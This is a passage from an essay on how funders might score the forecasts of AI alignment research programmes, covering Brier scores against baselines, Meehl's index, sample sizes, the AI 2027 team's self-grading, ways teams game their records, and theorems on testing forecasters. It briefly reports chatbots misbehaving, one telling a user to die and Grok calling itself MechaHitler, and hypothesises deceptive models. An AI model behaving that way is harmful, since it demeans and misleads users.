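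A raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If a programme correctly gives every outcome a probability of 0.95, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If it correctly gives 0.6, its expected score is 0.24. The first programme looks far better, although both state the true chances and anyone might have said 0.95. A funder can deal with this by scoring the baseline forecast on the same questions and subtracting the programme's score from the baseline's.

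Suppose the true chance of an outcome is p, the programme's forecast is p and the baseline forecast is q. By the formula above, the programme's expected penalty is p(1 − p) and the baseline's is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the programme's advantage averages (p − q)² per question. If the true chance is 0.8, that advantage is 0.36 against a baseline of 0.2, 0.01 against a baseline of 0.7, and zero if outsiders also forecast 0.8. The advantage is larger when the programme's forecast is further from what outsiders expected, which fits Lakatos's idea of novelty.

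The new score is still proper, because the programme's members can't change the baseline by changing their answer. If the true chance is p, outsiders say q and the members say r, the members gain (q − p)² − (r − p)² on average. For example, if the true chance is 0.5, outsiders say 0.3 and the members say 0.8, the members lose an average of 0.05 per question. They were right that the outsiders' forecast was too low, but their own was even further from the true chance.

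These gains are averages, and the gain on a single question can vary widely. When an outcome has a true chance of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2, a programme that assigns it a probability of 0.8 gains 0.60 if the outcome occurs and loses 0.60 if it doesn't.

### Meehl's index for numerical predictions

Researchers also predict quantities, such as a model's score on a test, and a near miss should then earn some credit. The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed an index for such cases in 1990. He was dissatisfied with his field, where most theories predicted only that one value would be higher than another.

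Meehl (1967) pointed out that greater experimental precision makes a test harder for a theory in physics but easier for one in psychology. Finer measurement is more likely to reveal an error when a physicist predicts an exact value. A psychologist who predicts only a difference is more likely to find one in a larger study, because almost everything is slightly related to everything else. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of the paper in which Meehl proposed his index, quotes his favourite evidence for this. When researchers gave thousands of people a 550-item personality questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 items. Meehl concluded in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) that readers learn almost nothing from the usual literature review of such weak predictions.

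His index multiplies two numbers, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, defines as follows:

- Closeness = 1 − (deviation / plausible range)
- Intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted interval / plausible range)

The plausible range is the span of values people would have considered possible beforehand. The deviation is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of the predicted interval, or zero if the value falls inside it. An exact prediction that comes true therefore scores 1. (Nalborczyk at one point gives such a prediction a closeness of 0, which must be a slip for a deviation of 0.) A prediction that covers half the range, as many in psychology do, can't score more than 0.5.

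Suppose the plausible range is 0 to 100 and the observed value is 53. A forecast of 40 to 50 misses by 3, so it scores 0.97 × 0.90, or 0.87. A forecast of 0 to 80 is correct but scores 1 × 0.20, or 0.20. Meehl wanted this result because the first forecaster took a risk and came close, while the second ruled out very little. He then averaged the index over a theory's tests and reported the average with the number of tests.

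But the index is not a proper scoring rule. The forecaster who said 0 to 80 could have named the midpoint, 40, as an exact prediction and scored 0.87 without knowing anything more. Naming the midpoint scores higher than naming the interval unless the observed value misses the interval by more than half the plausible range. Someone who knew nothing but named the middle of the scale would have scored 0.97 here, more than the forecaster who said 40 to 50. If all values from 0 to 100 were equally likely, that strategy would average 0.75.

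Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found a similar problem in simulations, where a prediction's precision influenced the index far more than its accuracy did. Meehl himself considered the index rough and tentative, according to *Appraising and Amending Theories*.

A funder can keep his idea that near misses count and still reward honesty by asking for the probability that the value will exceed each of several thresholds, then averaging the Brier scores of the answers. Suppose the thresholds are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the value turns out to be 53. A forecaster who expected a value near 45 might have said 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05, and would score about 0.01. One who thought any value from 0 to 80 equally likely should have said 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and would score about 0.09. Neither could expect a better score by pretending to be more certain.

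### Weights and overlapping questions

If every question counts equally, successes on a programme's auxiliary assumptions can hide failures of its hard core. To measure Negro's criterion of closeness to the core, a funder can ask outsiders how likely the outcome is if the hard core is right and how likely it is if the hard core is wrong, then weight the question by the difference. A question with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.1.

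Suppose a programme has two questions of the first kind and eight of the second. It loses 0.10 per question against the baseline on the first two and gains 0.05 on each of the others. The plain average is a gain of 0.02. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the average is (0.6 × −0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40) / 2, a loss of 0.04. Someone who chose the weights after seeing these results could decide whether the programme appears to beat the baseline, so the funder should register the weights along with the questions.

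A record with unequal weights is also less informative than an equally weighted record of the same length. The effective number of questions is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 2² / 0.8 = 5, so the ten questions are only as informative as five equally weighted ones.

Overlapping questions shrink the effective sample much further. If a programme's gains on any two of its n questions have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent questions is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions count as about four independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above five.

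Such correlations are likely in forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. So a single belief about the speed of progress can influence dozens of answers, which can all look good after an unexpectedly fast year. A funder can reduce this effect by averaging the scores on questions about each trend and counting each average as one question.

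### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose two programmes' mean Brier scores differ by 0.05. This is a respectable lead, somewhat larger than the one the best system for forecasting training faults had over always predicting the average rate. Assume also that the difference between the programmes' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, as it would if their forecasts were always 30 percentage points apart on questions equally likely to resolve yes or no.

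The standard error, which measures how far the average over n independent questions typically strays by luck, is 0.3 / √n. A common rule is to take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors:

0.05 = 2 × 0.3 / √n
√n = 12, so n = 144

Even 144 questions are hardly enough, because if the true gap is 0.05, the observed gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. A funder would need about 290 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of observing a gap above the threshold.

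No alignment agenda has come close to this. The researcher who tested small transformers on mazes and website visits registered three predictions, and Geodesic used five measures for each project. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the whole AI field, ends each edition with predictions that its team grades a year later. The team had graded 69 from eight editions, and at that rate it would take about 17 years to reach 144.

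The State of AI Report team gives no probabilities for its predictions, and its success rate depends considerably on how partial hits are scored. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the rate is 20 per cent, or 45 per cent with half credit. The team warns readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

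A programme's central predictions also tend to be settled last. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the predictions that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made two years earlier in an essay of the same name. It leaves open whether AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and whether the US government will start its own project to build such AI. His forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of superintelligence are also pending.

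A funder who required ten predictions from each agenda could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.19 or more (2 × 0.3 / √10). That may still be useful if the agendas disagree sharply. A programme that states the true chances needs 16p(1 − p) / (p − q)² questions to lead the baseline by two standard errors, where p is the true chance and q is the baseline's forecast. With a true chance of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2, this is about eight questions. With a baseline of 0.7, it is 256. Funders should therefore look for a few unrelated questions on which the programme and its rivals give very different probabilities, and should not rank agendas by small differences in their scores.

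### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI companies automating their own research and building superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team later had to combine many dated predictions into one verdict, as the members of an alignment agenda would, although *AI 2027* isn't itself an agenda.

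AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) covers 15 numerical predictions. The team estimated a pace for each, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They concluded that progress was roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

The team wanted to know how to adjust its forecasts of when AI would take off, and pace is a sensible measure for that. At a pace of 65 per cent, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before adjusting for an expected slowdown in computing power. But an average pace doesn't show whether everything is running a third slower or some trends are on time and others have stalled.

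The average also depends on how the team combined the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less central than what AI can do. This is a good reason, and the team published both sets of figures, but the choice would be more convincing if the team had fixed the weights in 2025.

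Single predictions have the same problem. The team predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. The actual rise was 19 per cent of the predicted rise. Meehl's index gives the same forecast 0.90 if the plausible range is 0 to 100, or 0.63 if the range is 72 to 100 because nobody expected the score to fall.

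An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called the prediction "remarkably close" because a model scored 82 per cent in late September. The review also gives a score of 80 per cent for the model that the team lists at 74.5. The two figures probably differ because companies often report a higher score for runs in which a model makes several attempts and submits the best. The prediction did not specify which kind of score would count.

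The team calculated two figures for the pace of progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Comparing progress with the team's published graph, which contained an error, gives 0.66, and comparing it with a corrected version gives 1.04. A strict judge would have to use the published graph.

Much of the shortfall in AI's speed-up of AI research comes from a lowered estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project told a reader that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was made before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A low pace here therefore doesn't mean that the speed-up grew slowly.

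These figures don't measure the team's forecasting skill, because the story did not attach probabilities to its predictions. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and accepted that detail makes a story less likely to be true. The story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

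The story has AI becoming a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but Lifland's own median forecast was 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At a steady 65 per cent of the story's pace, AI would reach that level in about March 2028, later than in the story but earlier than Lifland expected. If each author had published probabilities in 2025, readers could now score them separately.

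The grading also has no baseline, although the team cites a survey that could have provided part of one. Respondents predicted a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81, so they were too optimistic as well. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas the story had OpenAI's counterpart earning $18 billion a year and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Revenue may therefore be where the team showed the most insight, but on a scale of pace it counts only as slightly ahead of schedule.

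When the team graded the story again in the summer of 2026, it put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. It had removed the old predictions about test scores and computing power and split the one about AI research in two. Its biggest error was its prediction of how much the public cares about AI, and it wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this. The team disclosed these changes, but readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65 per cent reflects faster progress.

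The story's claims about alignment, which an alignment funder would care about most, got no numerical grade. At least one of them was testable within the year, although one reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that such claims can't be graded until something goes wrong. The story predicted that in 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as in 2023 and 2024, when one told a user to die, but it excluded behaviour that users had encouraged. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, partly at users' prompting, and the team could not decide whether this counted. If the prediction had included a probability and an outside judge had ruled on the outcome, it could have been given a Brier score.

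## How scored programmes protect themselves with safe or vague predictions

A proper scoring rule gives a programme's members no reason to misstate a probability, but they can still choose which outcomes to predict. Suppose two teams are perfectly calibrated. The first registers only outcomes with a chance of 0.97, so its expected Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.029. The second registers outcomes with a chance of 0.70, so its expected score is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the first team looks about seven times as good, although both reported their probabilities honestly.

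Now suppose outsiders gave the first team's outcomes a probability of 0.96 and the second team's 0.30. Each team's expected gain over this baseline is the squared difference between its forecast and the outsiders' forecast. That is 0.0001 for the first team and 0.16 for the second, so the teams' order reverses. The first team would need 1,600 questions to match the second team's expected gain from one.

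Subtracting a baseline removes the reward for safe questions, but it gives teams a reason to look for questions that outsiders will get wrong. Outsiders may get them wrong because the team has a better theory, or only because they haven't seen its latest laboratory results. A team that doubts its own theory can also limit its losses by predicting close to the baseline.

Safe predictions can hide losses too. Suppose a team loses 0.10 against the baseline on each of five bold predictions. If it adds 45 safe predictions that score the same as the baseline, its average loss falls from 0.10 to 0.01. A funder should therefore look at the total gain or loss as well as the average, and at how far the team's forecasts were from the baseline.

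### Six ways to flatter a record

The easiest way for a programme to protect its score is to predict what everyone already expects. For example, a team with a theory that AI models learn to deceive might register a 97% probability that some leading model will give false answers under pressure next year. If a baseline forecast is within a few points of the team's own, that shows the prediction was safe.

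Vague predictions are harder to spot than safe ones. Suppose a team predicts that "larger models will behave in a more goal-directed way", and there are four reasonable ways to measure this. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of supporting the prediction, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. A team that can pick the measure after seeing the results can therefore state a probability of 0.94 and be well calibrated. Many preregistrations in psychology are loose enough to allow this. A funder can check for vagueness by showing two judges made-up results before the real ones arrive. If the judges disagree about which results would count as a success, the prediction is too vague.

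Research teams can make vague predictions without meaning to deceive anyone. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants people to think he has accurate information, and whom they judge by comparing his report with what happens. He typically does better by not reporting exactly what he has seen, and he can credibly convey only part of it. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) adds that even good experts dislike admitting ignorance when they have a reputation to protect. A team whose theory has no bearing on a question may therefore give a vague answer when it should give none.

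A team can also predict something that it controls. It might give 0.95 to the claim that its lie detector will reach 90 per cent accuracy by December, on a test that it is still writing. If the detector reaches only 80 per cent, the team can remove the hardest cases from the test. The usual argument for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome, and when they can, the rule may encourage bad behaviour. Suppose a team gave itself a 10 per cent chance of finishing a proof by June, then found in May that it had nearly finished. Its Brier penalty would be 0.81 if it finished on time and 0.01 if it delayed past the deadline. Geodesic's publication measures have a similar weakness. A prediction is open to this problem if the team could change the outcome without anyone learning anything about AI.

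Programmes can also protect themselves by making many predictions and publicising only the few that succeed. Suppose a team's members make 60 independent predictions in papers, talks and posts, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true. Even with no insight, they can expect six successes and have about a 95 per cent chance of at least three, which is enough to look impressive in a grant application. A list of successes is therefore suspect if it leaves out the number of attempts.

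A team can make a prediction using private information and credit its theory for the result. Suppose a team works with an AI company and learns that the company will remove role-play from the next model's training data. The team predicts with probability 0.9 that the model will adopt false personas less often, and credits its theory of how personas form. Outsiders who don't know about the change say 0.4. If 0.9 is right, the team expects to gain 0.25, although its theory contributed nothing. To detect this, a funder can ask teams to declare any private information and early results with each prediction. The funder can then share these with a specialist who rejects the theory. If the specialist also says 0.9, the theory deserves no credit.

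Finally, a team can choose distant dates for its predictions. It might predict that AI systems able to run their own research will settle on stable goals by 2040. This prediction could be central to the team's theory, but the team may spend three or four grants before anyone can score it. A funder should check how many of a team's important predictions fall due before the next funding decision.

Young programmes may need the time, so a ban on distant dates would be too strict. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) suggests a compromise in which an expert has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. The paper proves that an expert who knows the process will pass and that an ignorant one can't manipulate the test, as long as people can learn about the process from data and eventually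 predict it well. Nobody has shown that alignment theories are about processes of this kind, but a funder can still ask for the date and hold the team to it.

### When only the winner gets paid

Some funding rules encourage exaggeration instead of caution, even when the scoring rule is proper, because they reward a programme's rank rather than its score. Suppose ten programmes answer the same ten independent questions, every outcome has a chance of 0.7, and a funder will renew only the programme with the best Brier score. If all ten programmes say 0.7, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of renewal. If one of them says 0.8 every time, it beats the others whenever at least eight outcomes occur, which happens about 38 per cent of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens only from 0.21 to 0.22.

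Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare two theories of how forecasters misreport. In the first, forecasters compete in a winner-take-all contest, and their forecasts end up too far apart. In the second, forecasters want to convince a market that they are well informed. If the market takes their forecasts at face value, they move those forecasts towards what everyone already expected. An alignment team with a secure grant and a reputation to lose is probably closer to the second case, while a team that will close unless it beats its rivals is closer to the first.

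Funders can't completely remove the temptation to exaggerate, because the public also rewards winners. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) notes that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of attention, so forecasters may exaggerate for a small chance of standing out.

In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan (2021) designed two single-prize contests in which forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs. In the first, the most accurate forecaster is the most likely to win but may lose.

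A simple lottery shows how small that advantage can be. Each of ten programmes starts with a 10 per cent chance of the prize, and the funder adds to that chance a tenth of the amount by which the programme's Brier score beats the average of the others. A programme gains nothing by exaggerating, because its chance of winning rises linearly as its Brier score improves, and the Brier score is a proper score. But a programme that scores 0.16 when its rivals average 0.21 has only a 10.5 per cent chance of winning, so the funder makes almost no use of the information in the scores.

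The second design picks the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. But it keeps forecasters honest only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change their beliefs about the others. Questions about AI often depend on the same trends, and alignment agendas have few questions, so this design is a poor fit for them too.

A funder could more simply replace the single prize with a fixed increase or cut in each programme's grant for every 0.01 its score gains or loses against the baseline. This would keep the scoring rule proper, but some money would go to mediocre programmes. A pass mark for renewal would work less well, because a team that expects to fall just short has a reason to gamble.

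### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists and statisticians have also studied whether a forecaster who controls neither the questions nor the outcomes can fake expertise. In their usual example, the forecaster gives a probability of rain every day. A tester who knows nothing about the weather then has to judge from the record whether the forecaster knows anything.

Useless forecasts can pass a calibration test. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of someone who always forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain in a place where it rains every other day. They argue for testing experts by their Brier scores instead.

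The forecaster who always says 50 per cent would have been poorly calibrated if it had rained on 80 per cent of days. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster therefore has to choose forecasts partly at random. If the opponent had to reveal their strategy first, including any odds they used, the forecaster could calculate and announce each day's chance of rain, which would produce a calibrated record. The minimax theorem in game theory implies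 that when both sides can randomise, the forecaster can do just as well without being told the opponent's strategy. So some randomised forecasting method works against every possible sequence of weather.

This result requires a long series of forecasts, with the answer to each one known before the next, and an opponent who can't foresee the forecaster's random choices. Measuring calibration with a different scoring rule doesn't help the tester, because *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that calibrated forecasts remain calibrated under every bounded proper rule. But the trick works only on calibration. For example, if each day's weather is a fair coin toss, nobody can keep their full Brier score below 0.25 in the long run.

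In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument to almost any test of a single forecaster. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) lists his assumptions that the test ends after a finite number of forecasts and that anyone who states the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows the rules of such a test, but nothing about the weather, can be just as likely to pass as one who states the true probabilities. Keeping the rules secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

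A pass mark on a proper score doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, the tester would have to know beforehand how predictable the weather is. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can do on coin tosses, but it would be terrible for forecasts of whether the sun will rise. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show whether one forecaster is right.

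### Falsifiable and worthless

These theorems are about probabilities, but Popper had a stricter requirement, that a theory rule something out. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) shows that this requirement doesn't screen out ignorant experts either. In its model, Alice wants to buy a theory from Bob but can't tell whether he knows anything. She pays him for a theory that declares some outcome impossible, and fines him if that outcome occurs.

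In a 2008 draft, Olszewski and Sandroni explain the idea with an urn containing balls of ten colours. Alice offers Bob £100 to name a colour that won't come up in a single draw, with a fine of £900 if it does. An expert who has seen inside the urn can always find a colour with a chance of 10 per cent or less, so he expects to make at least £10. But if Bob knows nothing about the urn, he can pick a colour at random. He then has a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine, whatever is in the urn, so he also expects to make £10. Any terms that a real expert would always accept will therefore attract frauds too.

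With more data, Bob can protect himself better by choosing a long sequence of outcomes at random and declaring it impossible, because it will almost certainly never occur. An alignment team could do the same with an abandonment condition, by promising to give up its theory if ranking the next eight models by honesty score puts their names in alphabetical order. The promise is clear, public and falsifiable, but if the order is random, the chance of having to keep it is about 1 in 40,000. Before giving a team credit for an abandonment condition, a funder should ask outsiders how likely it is to be met.

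Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that some tests of this kind can work. They distinguish verification contracts, in which Alice pays Bob when the data agree with his theory, from refutation contracts, in which she pays him at the start and he pays when the data go against it. Some refutation contracts can separate the expert from the fraud, but no verification contract can, at least under some technical conditions on the payments.

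Their example uses Popper's swans. Alice pays Bob a small fee for any theory about the colours of the swans they will see. Bob must pay a large penalty if at least the first m swans are white and a later one is not. Alice sets m after she receives his theory, making it large enough that the theory gives this outcome almost no chance. An informed Bob accepts because he is very unlikely to pay the penalty. An ignorant Bob can choose his theory at random, but nearly all the theories he might choose will have an m below some very large number. If the first non-white swan appears after more than that many white ones, he will almost certainly have to pay.

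The ignorant Bob refuses this contract only because he judges every contract by its worst possible outcome. Someone less pessimistic would take the fee and assume such an odd sequence won't occur. Alice must also be willing to watch swans forever. The result shows that separating the two is possible in principle, but it doesn't give funders a contract they could use.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) conclude, more encouragingly, that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information. In the urn example, suppose the real expert can run a test that rules out one colour for certain. He would then accept a fine of £2,000, because he never expects to pay it. The ignorant Bob would expect to lose £100. Research teams can run experiments before they commit themselves, so their situation seems closer to this version of the example than to one where nobody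 can examine the urn further.

*Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can also avoid rejection if they are allowed to remain sceptical of a general claim however much evidence supports it. A tester can fix this by requiring them to accept that a claim with enough evidence behind it is probably true. A funder could similarly ask a team how many successful experiments would make it confident and, after that many successes, require it to give the next experiment a probability of success close to 1.

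### Comparing rivals

A tester can do better with two forecasters than with one. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The tester needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities and can reach any chosen level of reliability in a fixed time.

The test works much like a likelihood ratio. Whenever the ignorant forecaster's probabilities differ from the true ones, the informed forecaster on average gives a higher probability to what happens, and this lead grows over time. The ignorant forecaster can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same probabilities as the informed one, and then it hardly matters which of the two the tester believes. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) also compares two experts by a likelihood ratio, which identifies the informed one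 in finite time if their forecasts differ enough.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose grouping days by what the other forecasters predicted and checking each forecaster's calibration within each group. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain, and a rival says 90 per cent on half the days and 10 per cent on the rest. If the rival is right, it rains on 90 per cent of the days when the rival said 90 per cent, so the first forecaster's 50 per cent is wrong for those days. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others predict.

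Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the two experts is informed. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni studied the case where no forecaster knows the truth, and found that each can still produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify an informed forecaster.

### What applies to ten research questions

Foster and Vohra's calibration trick hardly applies to a research programme. It requires many forecasts, each made after the previous one is resolved, whereas an alignment team might register ten on the same day. But ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration well, so a team can pass a calibration test without the trick.

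Sandroni's conclusion is more relevant, because a short test is even easier to pass. Suppose a team gives each of ten independent outcomes a probability of 0.8, and the funder wants at most a 5 per cent risk of failing a team whose forecasts are correct. The funder can then fail the team only if five or fewer outcomes occur, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if 0.8 were correct. If the true probability were only 0.6, the team would still pass about 63 per cent of the time without any strategy.

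The theorems allow better tests of a single forecaster when the tester knows something about the process. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) construct a test that ignorant forecasters can't manipulate. It applies when the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. The test might suit many runs of one experiment on one AI model, but it wouldn't suit forecasts about successive generations of models, because the order matters there.

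The advice to compare rivals is the part that carries over best to alignment agendas, but the guarantee does not carry over. Nobody running an alignment agenda knows the true probabilities, so a funder can conclude at most that one agenda's forecasts were better than another's on these questions. With ten questions, the funder can conclude even this only if the two agendas' forecasts differ sharply.

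Funders can also take some comfort from the theory, because the proofs show only that a successful random strategy exists, and carrying it out may be extremely hard. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which most experts think no ordinary computer can do. Alignment teams are unlikely to be attempting such a strategy.

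A team that writes its own questions can get a good record by choosing easy ones. This is easier than strategic randomising, but the theorems leave it out because in their models the forecaster is given a question for each day's weather or each swan. Funders should therefore worry much more about who chooses the questions than about strategic randomising.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to give every programme the same questions. Teams should submit their forecasts before they see anyone else's, so that a weak team can't copy a strong one. Foster and Hart show that, over a long series, even someone with no knowledge can beat a badly calibrated forecaster by replacing each of the forecaster's probabilities with how often events assigned that probability have occurred so far.

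A common list of questions, however, will favour agendas that are close to current experiments. A theory of ideal agents, for example, may have nothing to do with next year's chatbots. Teams should therefore be able to leave a question blank and receive the baseline forecast, which gives them a gain of zero.

Letting teams skip questions restores little of their freedom to choose what to predict. If a team believes the true chance is p and outsiders say q, it expects to gain (p − q)² by answering, which is never negative, so a team that trusts its own numbers has no reason to skip a question except the effort and risk of answering. Many blanks suggest that a team's theory has little to do with the questions, or that its members don't trust the theory. Since experts dislike admitting ignorance, the funder should make clear that leaving some blanks is normal.

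Another remedy is to let rivals write the questions. They have a reason to test a theory's weak points, which the programme's own members may prefer to avoid. But they may also write questions that are irrelevant to the hard core, or draw on their own private results. One compromise is for two programmes to write five questions each. Each side may then reject two of the other's questions, giving its reasons in public. This takes a lot of time, as Christiano and Yudkowsky found when they tried to agree on a single bet. A small field may also have no rival who understands the theory well enough to write a fair question.

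A funder can also choose at random which questions count. Suppose independent writers draft 200 questions, the teams answer all of them, and the funder then draws 20 to settle and score. The teams have to take every question seriously, and nobody knows beforehand which outcomes would be worth influencing. The scoring rule stays proper because a question's chance of selection doesn't depend on how a team answers it.

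Answering 200 questions takes about 17 hours at five minutes each, and scoring a random draw of only 20 makes the result less precise. If the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average gain is 0.067 with 20 questions and 0.021 with all 200. The random draw is worthwhile mainly when questions take little work to write but a lot to settle. It gives no protection if a programme wrote the whole list and made every question safe.

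Giving credit only for beating a baseline is probably the most important remedy, but funders have to count losses as well as gains. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a team believes the chance is 0.6. If the funder treats losses as zero, an honest forecast of 0.6 gains 0.09 when the outcome occurs, for an average of 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.054. A forecast of 1 gains 0.25, for an average of 0.15, so the team can almost triple its expected credit by claiming to be certain. Counting losses fixes this, but the baseline costs money to collect and depends on specialists on the panel revealing insider facts.

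Cancelled questions create a similar problem if they carry no penalty. Suppose a team with no insight gives a probability of 0.8 to outcomes that outsiders put at 0.4, and the outsiders are right. The team gains 0.32 on each success and loses 0.48 on each failure, so it loses 0.16 on average. If it can get three-quarters of its failures cancelled, perhaps by saying the experiment didn't go as planned, it gains an average of 0.056 for each question it registered.

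A funder could remove the team's incentive to cancel questions by giving every cancelled question the same 0.48 penalty as a failure. But a team that had one question in ten cancelled through bad luck, for instance because a company withdrew a model, would then lose an average of 0.048 per question, which is almost all of a respectable lead over the baseline.

It would be fairer to penalise the team only when it caused the cancellation, by wording the question badly or changing the experiment. An outside judge should decide whether it did, if possible before seeing the result. When the cause was outside the team's control, the funder can replace the question with the next one on a reserve list that the team has already answered. This requires writing more questions and collecting more forecasts, but it prevents the team from choosing the replacement.

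## What to do when a registered prediction fails

When a registered prediction fails, the programme's members can nearly always keep their hard core by revising an auxiliary assumption. This has led to some great discoveries and some long, fruitless searches. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which led to the discovery of Neptune. He later used the same reasoning to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet that doesn't exist.

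By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's laws were right and the list of planets was incomplete. He worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that point. A planet placed at random along the zodiac would have about a 1 in 180 chance of being that close.

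In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He again blamed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor then claimed to have seen a dark spot cross the sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses and on days when it should have passed in front of the sun, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

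Nobody could have told from the logic of the Neptune and Vulcan proposals which would succeed. Both kept Newton's laws and predicted a new planet that astronomers could look for. In 1859 Vulcan may even have seemed more likely to succeed, because astronomers had found Neptune by the same method thirteen years earlier.

### Three ways for a revision to be ad hoc

Lakatos thought a revision could be ad hoc, meaning that it only patches a hole, in three ways:

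- **It predicts nothing new.** His examples are changes of wording in pseudosciences. An alignment team would be doing this if it responded to a model's unexpected honesty by redefining deception.
- **It makes new predictions, but none of them comes true.** Lakatos's example is the proposal by Lorentz and Fitzgerald that moving bodies shrink, which explained why physicists could not detect the earth's motion through the ether.
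- **It makes new predictions but doesn't follow from the programme's plan.** Max Planck's first formula for heat radiation in 1900 was of this kind, and Planck himself found it arbitrary.

Proposing the planet Vulcan was a legitimate revision in 1859, but it became ad hoc as searches failed to find the planet. A funder can tell whether a revision predicts anything new as soon as a team proposes it, but has to wait to see whether those predictions come true. Whether a revision follows from the team's plan is a matter of judgement, though it helps if the team wrote the plan down beforehand.

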